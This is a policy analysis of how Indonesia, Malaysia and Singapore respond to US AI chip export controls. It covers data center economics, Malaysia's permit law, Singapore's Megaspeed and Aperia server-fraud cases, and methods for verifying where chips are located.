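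Indonesia has reasons not to go further too quickly. CNA reports that analysts warned of harm to investment and operations there. Antara News has reported a $5 billion AI data center investment in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, and a minister's view that the country has room for both Chinese and American AI projects. A strict law against Chinese renters would make the minister's position hard to maintain.

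On December 1 Jacob Helberg of the US State Department said that only trusted partners would keep their access to American technology. He looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and other countries in the region on secure exports, according to Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026). The article on his briefing includes no specific terms. By then Indonesia had offered better customer checks and a dialogue, but it did not know how many chips or how quick a license it could expect in return.

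## Malaysia and the economic stakes of hosting data centers

Malaysia's trade minister, like Indonesia's digital minister, responded to the November rule by urging operators to comply and asking the United States what compliance required. Data centers and cloud services made up nearly 44% of all the investment Malaysia's government approved in the first half of 2026, and roughly half of the country's data center capacity appears to serve Chinese companies. The government has to weigh the income from those customers against the risk of US restrictions on the whole country.

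### The size of the industry

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026) puts the government's figure up to June 2026 at 385.7 billion ringgit ($92.1 billion). Approvals over the next three months bring the total to about $99 billion.

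*Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that approved data center investment was 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021, or 0.4% of all approved investment. By the first half of 2026, it had jumped to 95.8 billion ringgit. Approved money is not yet spent, though, and companies may build slowly or cancel. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) counts 55 data centers in operation out of 117 approved projects.

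Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore, is Malaysia's main data center hub. It had almost no large data centers in 2021. Singapore is short of land and power, and it paused approvals of new data centers from 2019 to 2022. Companies that wanted to be close to Singapore's customers and undersea cables built in Johor instead.

Malaysia's current data center capacity is about 1.4 gigawatts. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that the 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23.5 gigawatts, nearly 17 times as much. Peninsular Malaysia's total electricity demand peaked at only about 20 gigawatts in 2024, which suggests that many of these projects will probably be delayed, scaled down or never opened.

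Industry sources told Teoh that about half of the 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that more than 45% of capacity in Malaysia and Thailand has links to China. The two figures measure slightly different things, because Garcia Herrero also considers who owns the data centers, and a Chinese-owned center can have other customers. For Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore and Indonesia together, the estimate is 32%, but it would be 63% if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. The range is wide because there is no public data on tenants.

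Some of this capacity runs social media and online shops, which may fall outside the US rule. But the rule's threshold is only 333 B200s, which need less than 1 megawatt at about 2 kilowatts per chip, while half of Malaysia's capacity is 700 megawatts. Nvidia already required its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. Within that limit, a partner with 5,000 B200s could have rented 2,450 of them to Chinese companies, about seven times the new threshold.

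### Who gains from a data center

A data center benefits several groups, and they would lose different amounts if Chinese customers left.

| Gain | Who receives it | If Chinese customers leave |
|---|---|---|
| Land and construction | Landowners, builders and the state government | Past payments are safe, but later phases may stop |
| Electricity sales | The national utility | Sales fall until other customers use the servers |
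| Tax | Mainly the federal government | Little changes at first where tax incentives apply |
| Jobs | Many construction workers, then a much smaller permanent staff | Construction jobs go first |
| A domestic cloud industry | Local operators such as the conglomerate YTL, and their lenders | Probably the largest loss, because local operators need licenses that American rivals do not |

The investment total overstates what Malaysia earns. Chips make up a large part of the cost of an AI data center, and Malaysia imports them, so much of the money goes abroad. The government also gave up tax revenue to attract the projects. Approved data centers can qualify for a tax allowance to deduct their capital spending from taxable income for up to ten years, so a company that spends heavily on servers may owe little income tax for much of that time.

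Electricity sales bring in money sooner, but the utility first has to build lines and secure power. A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that operators may have contracted for large amounts of electricity to lock in the price, reserving half of it for Chinese clients. Their expected profit could exceed the penalty for not using the power. If the clients do not come, the utility could be left with equipment that nobody needs yet.

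Data centers also use a lot of water for cooling. In 2024 a Johor state committee rejected nearly 30% of data center applications to protect water and power supplies. A host without enough water and power to serve every customer loses less by turning away Chinese ones.

The people who gain from data centers are often different from those US penalties would hurt. Johor benefits most from the construction. Malaysia's states control land and water, but the federal government sets trade policy. US import restrictions could harm an electronics factory in Penang, at the other end of the peninsula, that earns nothing from Johor's data centers.

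### When a host should turn a customer away

Suppose a host government cares only about money. It should restrict a customer when the expected cost of US penalties is greater than the income it would lose:

*chance of penalties × cost of penalties > income lost*

The chance here is the added risk of a US penalty from keeping this customer, since the United States might penalize the host for other reasons anyway.

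In an invented example, a Chinese customer brings the host's economy $200 million a year, and US penalties would cost that economy $5 billion. The host breaks even when the yearly chance of penalties is 4%, because 4% of $5 billion is $200 million. It keeps the customer if the chance is lower and restricts the customer if the chance is higher.

The table changes one assumption at a time. All its figures are invented.

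| Situation | Loss from restricting the customer | Cost of US penalties | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $200 million | $5 billion | 4% |
| American companies take over most of the space | $50 million | $5 billion | 1% |
| China may retaliate | $400 million | $5 billion | 8% |
| Chinese chips soften a US cutoff | $200 million | $4 billion | 5% |
| The customer stays but uses Chinese chips | $100 million | $5 billion | 2% |

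Malaysia loses less money when Chinese tenants leave if American companies want the space. American demand is less certain now because President Trump announced in November that he would restrict US companies from building data centers overseas. Kenanga Research, a Malaysian research house, estimates that this could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, according to Xinhua. American tenants can also weaken the US threat to cut off chips, because a cutoff that exempted them would cost Malaysia less and raise the break-even chance.

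The figure for Chinese retaliation assumes a 5% chance that China would respond with measures costing $4 billion, which adds $200 million to the expected loss. China has many ways to retaliate because it is Malaysia's largest trading partner. It is also a large investor, contributing about 38 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about 60 billion from the United States. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of Southeast Asia's appeal to its willingness to do business with both countries. A host that openly bars Chinese customers loses some of that appeal.

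Until November 2026, most rentals of AI chips in data centers were lawful under US rules, so there was almost no risk of penalties for allowing them, and Malaysia had no financial reason to ask who the renters were. The new rule raised that risk without changing the income from rentals.

A government will probably restrict fewer customers than this calculation suggests. The income arrives every year and goes to companies that can lobby to keep it, while the penalties are uncertain and would fall on many people who do not expect them. The government also has to know who its data centers' customers are before it can weigh each one.

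### Chinese chips as an alternative

Chinese chips could make a host like Malaysia either less or more willing to help enforce US export rules. If they could replace American chips, a US cutoff would hurt less, so the host would have less reason to help. But a Chinese customer who could switch to Chinese chips might stay in Malaysia without using anything the United States controls. The host could then restrict that customer's use of American chips without losing much business.

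For now both effects are weak. Garcia Herrero reports that leading chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon perform about 55% to 75% below Nvidia's H100. A data center would need two to four of them to match one H100, before any losses from linking more chips. Chinese AI developers also compete with phone and car companies for the limited output of SMIC, China's main chipmaker, which leaves few chips for export.

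Chinese companies rent data center capacity in Malaysia largely because they can use American chips there. If they had enough good Chinese chips, they could run many of those chips at home. Companies that serve users in Southeast Asia might still want servers nearby, and some of their work could run on weaker chips.

In May 2025, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would be the first to run servers with Huawei's Ascend AI chips "at national scale", with 3,000 units in place by 2026. Less than a week earlier, BIS had warned companies that using Ascend chips could violate US export controls. Teo's office withdrew her remarks without explanation a day after the announcement, Bloomberg reported, and Huawei said that it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. The government's quick retreat suggests that it valued access to American chips more than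 a modest Chinese project.

### The July 2025 export permit

Two months later, after pressure from Washington, Malaysia introduced its own control. On July 14, 2025, its Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through Malaysia, would need a permit. In *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), MITI also told companies to meet their international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses".

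The permit is based on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. An exporter must give 30 days' notice if it knows or suspects that the goods will be used for a "restricted activity". The act defines this as work on weapons of mass destruction or dealings with people who do such work.

Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the law, read plainly, does not require notice from an exporter who has no reason to suspect a link to such weapons. A smuggler who sent servers to a Chinese internet company could therefore argue that the law did not apply. MITI takes a broader view, and stated in November 2026 that all exports and transit of these chips had needed a permit since July 2025 (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal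 chip re-exports*). The ministry could remove the doubt by adding the chips to the control list, a step it was considering when it announced the permit.

A person who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million ringgit. A company can be fined up to 20 million ringgit, or about $4.8 million. That is less than 0.2% of the value of the servers in the US indictment over Super Micro, so the prison term is probably the stronger deterrent.

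The permit applies only when AI chips leave or pass through Malaysia, not when they are imported. A company could import 10,000 chips, sell half to another company in Malaysia and rent remote access to the rest to a customer in China without asking MITI. Since November, both the sale and the rental could require a US license.

The Malaysian government does not appear to have announced any prosecution under the permit. Sixteen months after introducing it, MITI was still working with customs to find out whether imported chips had been re-exported, and whether legally. A deputy minister told parliament about this review on November 19 (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Without an import permit requirement, MITI probably has to use customs records to work out which chips should be in the country. Those records may still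 support a case, because giving customs false information about such goods is a separate offense.

### A trade agreement that never took effect

In October 2025 the United States and Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade that would have gone well beyond the permit. USTR's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, mentions cooperation on export controls only in general terms. Hector (2025), a critic of the agreement, quotes Article 5.2 as requiring Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the US". According to Hector, Malaysia would also have had to help restrict its nationals' dealings with companies on the Entity List.

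That would have helped with a problem common to many hosts, which have no legal way to act against a company that only the United States has blacklisted. But critics in Malaysia opposed it as a loss of sovereignty. MITI replied that a neighboring clause, Article 5.1, did not bind Malaysia to follow US sanctions and that Malaysia would take any action under its own law. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* reports that even the trade minister at the time acknowledged the deal was lopsided.

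Malaysia never ratified the agreement. On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs the agreement was meant to reduce. In March the new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called it "null and void" (The Star, *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling*, 2026). The analysis firm RANE (2026) noted that neither side had issued a formal written notice ending the agreement, so its legal status was unclear. There is no sign that the two governments have revived it since.

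Malaysia had accepted the export control clause as one of the conditions for lower tariffs. Once the court removed the tariffs, Malaysia had little reason to keep honoring the clause. The United States may face the same difficulty with other promises it obtains through threats, once those threats are gone.

### What operators and lenders expect to lose

Some of the costs came before BIS announced the new rule. By November 13, three days earlier, the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed had led investors to expect tighter controls. Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled, and that the delays could last six months. One investment banker said that no lender will deal with a company once the United States starts investigating it. YTL Power, whose data center business is an Nvidia partner, had lost an eighth of its market value, or 5.5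 billion ringgit, in a week.

The United States can put pressure on operators without the host government's help. Lenders have no duty to enforce US export rules, but they want their loans repaid, and an operator that cannot get chips has nothing to rent out. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy, told Mustaffa that projects without a clear way to comply could struggle to find funding. Investors had become more selective but had not left Johor.

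Mustaffa's source, the former project manager, said that up to half of the future capacity companies had signed for in Southeast Asia might not be built. Garcia Herrero expects Chinese-linked owners to suffer most, because their main tenants need licenses and the exemption for American companies does not cover the owners. Two such owners, Bridge and DayOne, hold 35% of the capacity of the ten largest operators. Southeast Asian banks are also exposed because they provided 31% of the region's syndicated data center loans.

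These are informed guesses, and some projects might have failed even without the rule, especially given how much electricity they would need. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) notes that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

Johari was more optimistic in public. He did not know how the rule would affect individual companies' financing, but he said that it would give investors "clear direction" and that Malaysia remained open to investment.

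### Telling operators to comply and checking that they do

On November 18 Johari said data center operators should comply with the US rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he planned to inform all 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. He also asked US officials to clarify the licensing terms and how the rule treats services to third parties.

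The government gave more specific advice on November 24, after BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. MITI had Malaysia's investment agency notify operators of the listing and advise them not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies. Operators can easily check a customer's name against such a short list, but the US rule also applies to Chinese companies that rent through a new, unlisted subsidiary.

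Malaysian officials would have trouble finding such a renter, because Malaysian rules do not require operators to disclose their end users. MITI officials do visit data centers, including those where Megaspeed's Malaysian unit is a tenant, but the ministry says these visits are routine monitoring and do not clear a company of wrongdoing.

On November 12, Johari cited a gap in the law to explain why the government had no plans to investigate Megaspeed's unit. If a company buys AI chips for its own use in data centers, he said, "I cannot see what law that we need to use" to investigate it. A week later, Reuters reported that the government was investigating the unit.

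Malaysia is considering a law that would let the government monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Companies planning a data center would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips they are bringing in. That would give the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) the initial chip count it lacks for enforcing its export permit. For the count to be complete, the law would also need to cover the 55 data centers already running. It would identify who rents the chips only if it also required operators to name their customers.

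Johari said in mid-November that Malaysia had received no evidence that data center tenants had illegally re-exported chips. Before proceeding, he said, the government would need to know who had re-exported chips and see the manifests they had submitted. "We cannot simply accuse," he added. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on November 13 that Malaysia would cooperate but had received no formal request from the United States or Singapore. Asking for evidence before accusing a company is reasonable, but many of the relevant records are in Malaysia, out of US officials' reach, so each government could end up waiting for the other. Malaysia could start by giving its tax incentives only to companies that disclose their customers, which would not require it to accuse anyone.

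## Singapore and the Megaspeed investigation

At least some of the servers that Malaysian officials are trying to trace reached Malaysia through Singapore. Companies in Singapore buy far more AI chips than its data centers use, so the government often has better records of the buyers than of the chips. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its prosecutors have charged five people in a case about false statements to American and Taiwanese server suppliers, and BIS inspected Megaspeed, a cloud company, there in 2025. In November 2026, Singapore was also working with Washington on a way to share more information.

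### Where the chips billed to Singapore go

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to Tham's *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026). This suggests that only about $5 of every $100 worth of chips Nvidia billed to Singapore stayed there, though the estimate is rough because it compares a share of revenue with a share of chips. In February 2025 a minister gave parliament a similar figure, saying that goods physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

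An invoice shows where the buyer is, which may be far from the servers. A multinational can order servers through its regional office in Singapore and have the factory ship them straight to Japan. Other servers pass through Singapore's port or airport on their way to another country.

| What happens in Singapore | Amount | What Singapore's government can find out |
|---|---|---|
| A company there pays, but the goods go straight elsewhere | Most of the 22% | Who owns the buyer and who paid it |
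| The goods pass through | No public figure | The destination declared to customs |
| A company installs the chips there | About 1% of Nvidia's chips | Where the chips are and, with the operator's records, who uses them |

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on November 21, 2026 that Singapore had "no control, no visibility" over how chips are used in the countries they go to, as Yew reported in *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position* (2026). Even so, Singapore's records could help other countries. If a Singapore company bought servers that are now in Malaysia, Malaysian customs may know only which local company received the crates. Singapore's company register can identify the buyer's directors and shareholders, and its banks know where the money came from.

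### What Singapore can prosecute

Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). But it expects companies to take those controls into account. It can prosecute a company that evades them only for an offense under its own law.

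The Strategic Goods (Control) Act is Singapore's closest equivalent to the US rules. It requires permits for goods on a list that follows the international control regimes, and for any goods the exporter knows or suspects are meant for weapons of mass destruction. Because BIS's controls on AI chips go well beyond those regimes, a company can break US law without breaking this act. In July 2026, police listed charges in the server case, none of them under the act.

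Singapore can also prosecute false customs declarations under its Regulation of Imports and Exports Act. Singapore Customs' *Three Companies and Three Individuals Charged Over Alleged Scheme* (2026) describes a case in which the accused allegedly lied about the origin of mattresses worth more than S$23 million ($18 million), apparently to avoid US import duties. Singapore does not collect those duties, but it can punish false statements to its own officials. The same law could apply to a company that declared Malaysia as the destination of servers it meant to send to China. The law is less useful when the servers never pass through Singapore, because there may be no declaration to check.

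Singapore has relied most on fraud law, which covers lies told to a supplier. US rules give server makers a strong reason to ask buyers who will use the equipment. A buyer who lies in reply may be committing fraud in Singapore, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, whether or not the sale broke US law. Singapore can therefore punish a common method of evading US controls without applying the controls themselves.

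This approach has gaps because it depends on someone telling a lie. A supplier may know the real destination and never ask for a false statement. Until November 2026, an operator that openly rented chips to a Chinese company usually had no reason to lie about it. The new US rule on rentals could narrow that gap because suppliers now have to ask data centers about their customers. An operator in Singapore that hides a Chinese renter from its supplier could face fraud charges there.

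### The prosecution over servers sent to Malaysia

Singapore began its investigation after an anonymous tip that companies were exporting servers that might contain Nvidia chips to Malaysia and perhaps onward. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said in March 2025 that the tip had not come from any country, according to AsiaOne. Police began investigating 22 people and companies in February 2025 and charged the first three men on February 27.

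The main charges concern the Aperia group, a set of Singapore technology companies. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), three Aperia executives allegedly conspired to deceive Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 by telling them that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Chua reported in *Nvidia chips case* (2026) that the preliminary investigation found that servers from Dell and Super Micro had gone to Singapore companies and then to Malaysia.

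A fourth defendant, Li Ming, allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them to others. Such a claim could help a smuggler explain a large order, because a leasing company has a reason to buy many more servers than it needs for its own work. To test the claim, a supplier would have to ask about the company's customers as well as its premises.

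Prosecutors added money laundering charges in 2026 and charged companies for the first time that July. Police froze or seized assets worth about S$56 million ($43 million), and one house accounts for nearly all of that value. Aperia's former chief executive, Alan Wei, allegedly paid for the house partly with S$38 million from the fraud.

On November 13 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, and two companies linked to him. They allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). If each server held eight AI chips, a common design, that would be about 7,300 chips. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Prosecutors can therefore pursue a later buyer who never spoke to Dell or Super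 Micro.

No court appears to have ruled on any of the charges by early December 2026. Wei and the three Aperia companies are contesting all the charges against them, according to Alkhatib's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Their lawyers want the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time and say the sales had to comply with several countries' rules. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or the server suppliers of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore.

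The charges are about what buyers told suppliers, so prosecutors can win by proving that Aperia was not the real end user, without proving that the chips reached China. This makes the case easier to prove, but a conviction may not tell BIS where the servers are now, which is what it wants to know. In 2025 officials did not say whether the servers were subject to US export controls, according to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*.

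### What Megaspeed did with its chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power and was an Nvidia partner, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore can shape standard for trusted AI data centres* (2026). It has affiliates in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports an allegation that Megaspeed funneled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with US inspections. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including the server, $7.5 billion would buy almost 190,000 chips, nearly four times the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for one country.

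Whether Megaspeed's business was legal depends largely on how the Chinese companies got the use of the chips. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them out, most of its business was probably lawful before November 2026. If it sent them to China without a license, it broke US law. US officials suspect it may have helped move chips to China, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The company calls what it did "lawful business".

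Public evidence doesn't fully show where the chips went. The Ministry of Home Affairs says companies under investigation bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the servers did not enter the Singapore market. Police have been investigating whether someone then sent them on from Malaysia, contrary to what the companies had declared.

Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without chips, which, according to Ang, suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there. The discovery does not show where the chips are or whether they ever reached Indonesia.

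### Two investigations of the same company

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity, according to a joint statement with the Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month.

Singapore's police and customs had started their own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore learned of US interest in Megaspeed only on June 24, 2025, when BIS carried out an end-use check there. The two friendly governments had therefore been investigating the same company for about four months before Singapore knew of the US investigation.

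The US statement describes the check as a joint operation with Singapore's law enforcement. Singapore calls it a voluntary BIS check and says that its police interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang, the same day for their own case. Neither government has said what the inspectors found, but BIS gained access without having to threaten Singapore.

After the check, the US Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at Justice's request, and no charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by November 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

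Singapore's investigators soon needed help from the United States. To check what companies had declared in Singapore, police wanted records from the American supplier Supermicro. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Supermicro gave "limited cooperation". In July 2025 the police asked US authorities to help secure the company's cooperation, and from September they repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. The ministry says Singapore still received little.

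The US statement does not address this complaint. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, declined to guess why but said that law enforcement agencies often have reasons to withhold information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). The Justice Department had its own Megaspeed case to protect, and in March 2026 it charged a Supermicro co-founder over other shipments. Sharing evidence abroad could have complicated both cases.

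In February 2026 Singapore's police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations, but they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned the passport they had held for eight months and barred her from coming back. Singapore had to make that decision without Supermicro's records, though the records might not have changed it.

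Police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. None of the six has been in Singapore since February 2025, so even if prosecutors find enough evidence to charge them, Singapore may need another country to arrest and extradite them.

### The Entity List and what it changed

On November 23, 2026, BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Three of the seven are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or would do so, but its rule does not say that any diversion took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The listing is therefore a judgment about risk, which requires less evidence than a criminal conviction.

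One of the listed companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). If so, it already needed a license to buy advanced chips. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies have needed one since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026). The new listing extends the license requirement to everything subject to the EAR, including ordinary spare parts.

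The listing came 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so it mainly affects other sellers, such as resellers and makers of networking equipment. It does not recover the chips Megaspeed already has. It also does not make dealing with Megaspeed a crime in Singapore, though companies there have to weigh the risk of losing their own access to American goods if they do.

### What Singapore offers and what it wants

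Wong set out his government's position on November 17, the day after the United States announced that exporters would need a license to send advanced chips to Singapore. He offered to help the United States check how companies in Singapore use the chips, and he promised firm action against businesses that break Singapore's laws. He thought Singapore could manage losing some transshipment trade. He was more concerned about chips for companies and data centers in Singapore itself, according to Tham.

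A week later Wong said Singapore was working with Washington on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, 2026). The two governments want to share information, find out who ended up with Megaspeed's chips and verify the documents behind the sales. Wong also said the United States had not provided everything Singapore asked for. The governments have not published terms, so it is unclear which records Singapore would share or how quickly.

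Suppose a Singapore company buys 100 servers and has the factory send them straight to Thailand. Singapore could tell BIS who owns the buyer and where the money came from. BIS would know whom to suspect, but it would still have to ask Thailand whether the servers are there. Singapore would also need legal authority to hand over the records. Formal legal assistance often requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and breaking a US export rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore.

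In return, Singapore wants "trusted access" to advanced US technology for its own users. Teo discussed this with BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, on November 17, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements. The exchange could suit both sides. Singapore's own users need only a small share of Nvidia's chips, so licensing them would be a small concession for the United States. Singapore's records could also help BIS trace the much larger number of chips that companies in Singapore buy for use elsewhere.

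Singapore's refusal to enforce US controls as such also helps it in its relations with China. Wong repeated this position in Beijing at the end of a four-day visit, where he welcomed Chinese companies that invest and hire in Singapore. He also called the abuse of Singapore's position to get around US export restrictions a "real concern". By prosecuting lies under its own law, Singapore can act against companies that abuse its position without officially joining a US campaign against China.

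On December 1, Jacob Helberg of the US State Department said Washington was impressed with Singapore's cooperation and wanted the country to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres", according to AsiaOne. He did not announce an exemption from the license requirement. Four days earlier, Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, could not confirm whether Nvidia had stopped server shipments to Singapore.

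### Why Singapore cooperates

Singapore may cooperate because its reputation as a business hub is worth more than the trade it would lose. About 6,000 US companies operate there, and suppliers and banks need to trust a Singapore company's paperwork. Chips that pass only through a company's accounts bring some tax and fees but few jobs, and they use no local land or electricity. Malaysia has much more to lose because about half of its data center capacity serves the Chinese market. The mattress case fits this explanation because Singapore acted against false paperwork unrelated to chips, although it may have wanted to avoid trouble over US tariffs.

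A less flattering explanation is that Singapore helps when the US government is paying attention. In January 2025, US lawmakers singled out Singapore in a letter that urged strict licensing for countries unwilling to crack down on shipments to China. US officials were also investigating whether the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had bought restricted chips through Singapore. Singapore charged the first three men within weeks. By then, the alleged fraud had been going on for 15 months, and the investigation had started only after an anonymous tip.

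Singapore had begun cooperating before the Megaspeed scandal and the license requirement, contrary to the simplest version of this criticism. BIS carried out its check in June 2025, four months before the US investigation of Megaspeed drew public attention. By July 2026, four months before the United States announced the license requirement, Singapore had also charged four people and four companies. But Wong did not publicly describe the planned mechanism until after that announcement, and the need for licenses probably gave his government a reason to move faster.

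BIS's files should show how many checks it requested in Singapore before November 2026, how many took place and how long each took. Those records could help settle whether reputation or pressure better explains Singapore's cooperation. Reputation would be the better explanation if Singapore was already arranging checks promptly before the issue drew much attention, rather than reducing delays only after the license requirement. It would also help to know how many cases Singapore's customs officers have opened from their own screening, without a tip or a US inquiry.

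Singapore's cooperation will be tested again if it gets the access it wants. Malaysia's trade minister declared a promise to align with US export controls void once the tariffs behind it were gone. If Singapore keeps sending BIS useful records after its own companies can buy chips freely, the threat of licensing cannot be the main reason it cooperates. A case against a large Chinese investor would be even stronger evidence, because it would put at risk the jobs and investment that Wong praised in Beijing.

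## Proposals for checking where the chips are

Singapore's records can show who paid for a server, but BIS also needs to know where the server went. Avellar and Grunewald examine six ways to find out and think all of them could be working within about a year. Three put a person or a camera in the data center. The others rely on paperwork, on chips that the owner sends back on request, or on how long a chip takes to respond to a message. Nvidia has said it will require a response-time check from some customers, and Congress is close to requiring location checks by law.

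The table gives Avellar and Grunewald's ratings of each method's effectiveness and intrusiveness. The last column lists what each method would need from a host government. BIS would accredit private firms as the auditors, under a scheme that does not exist yet.

| Method | Who carries it out | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Needed from the host government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | Low | Not invasive | Customs and company records, once a foreign firm has resold the chips |
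| On-site inspection | BIS or an auditor | High | Invasive | Permission to enter the building and question staff |
| Remote video | BIS or an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Permission for cameras that send footage abroad |
| Auditor-directed walkthrough | BIS or an auditor, with the operator's staff | Medium | Relatively invasive | Permission for a foreign inspection by live video |
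| Random return requests | BIS or an auditor picks the chips and the owner ships them | High | Relatively invasive | No legal obstacle to handing chips to a US embassy |
| Delay-based location | The chip maker runs the system, and the exporter or user starts each check | High | Not invasive | No ban on the signals, and preferably sites for servers |

### Tracing the documents

Document tracing starts with a random sample, since nobody could follow every chip through all its distributors and resellers. The checker compares the export license, the electronic shipping record, the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's end-use statement to see whether the names, quantities and destinations agree. The checker then compares those papers with what actually moved, using the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the receiving warehouse's records. Certification schemes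 for sustainable commodities work in much the same way. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

Because BIS may be unable to obtain a foreign reseller's documents, Avellar and Grunewald would use document tracing mainly to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

Documents can be false even when they match. In the Singapore case, Aperia's executives allegedly told server makers that an Aperia company would be the end user. An inspector who compared the purchase orders with the end-use statements might have found the same false name on both.

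### Inspecting in person or by video

Before an on-site inspection, the operator sends the inspectors the export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping logs and the names of the staff who will accompany them. On arrival, the inspectors check the staff's credentials. They read the serial numbers on a random sample of chips, compare them with the operator's inventory, test whether the equipment runs and look for altered labels. They also take photographs stamped with the time and place and write a report that BIS can use when the operator next needs a license.

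A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence, since US prosecutors allege that defendants in a 2026 case deceived inspectors. Attestation is better because a running chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer stored in it. Attestation takes longer, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest reading serial numbers first and using attestation to confirm the result.

Inspectors don't have to test every chip. If they choose the sample at random, their chance of picking at least one missing chip is:

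*1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^number of chips checked*

| Share of chips missing | 5 checked | 30 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 10% | 41% | 96% | Almost 100% |

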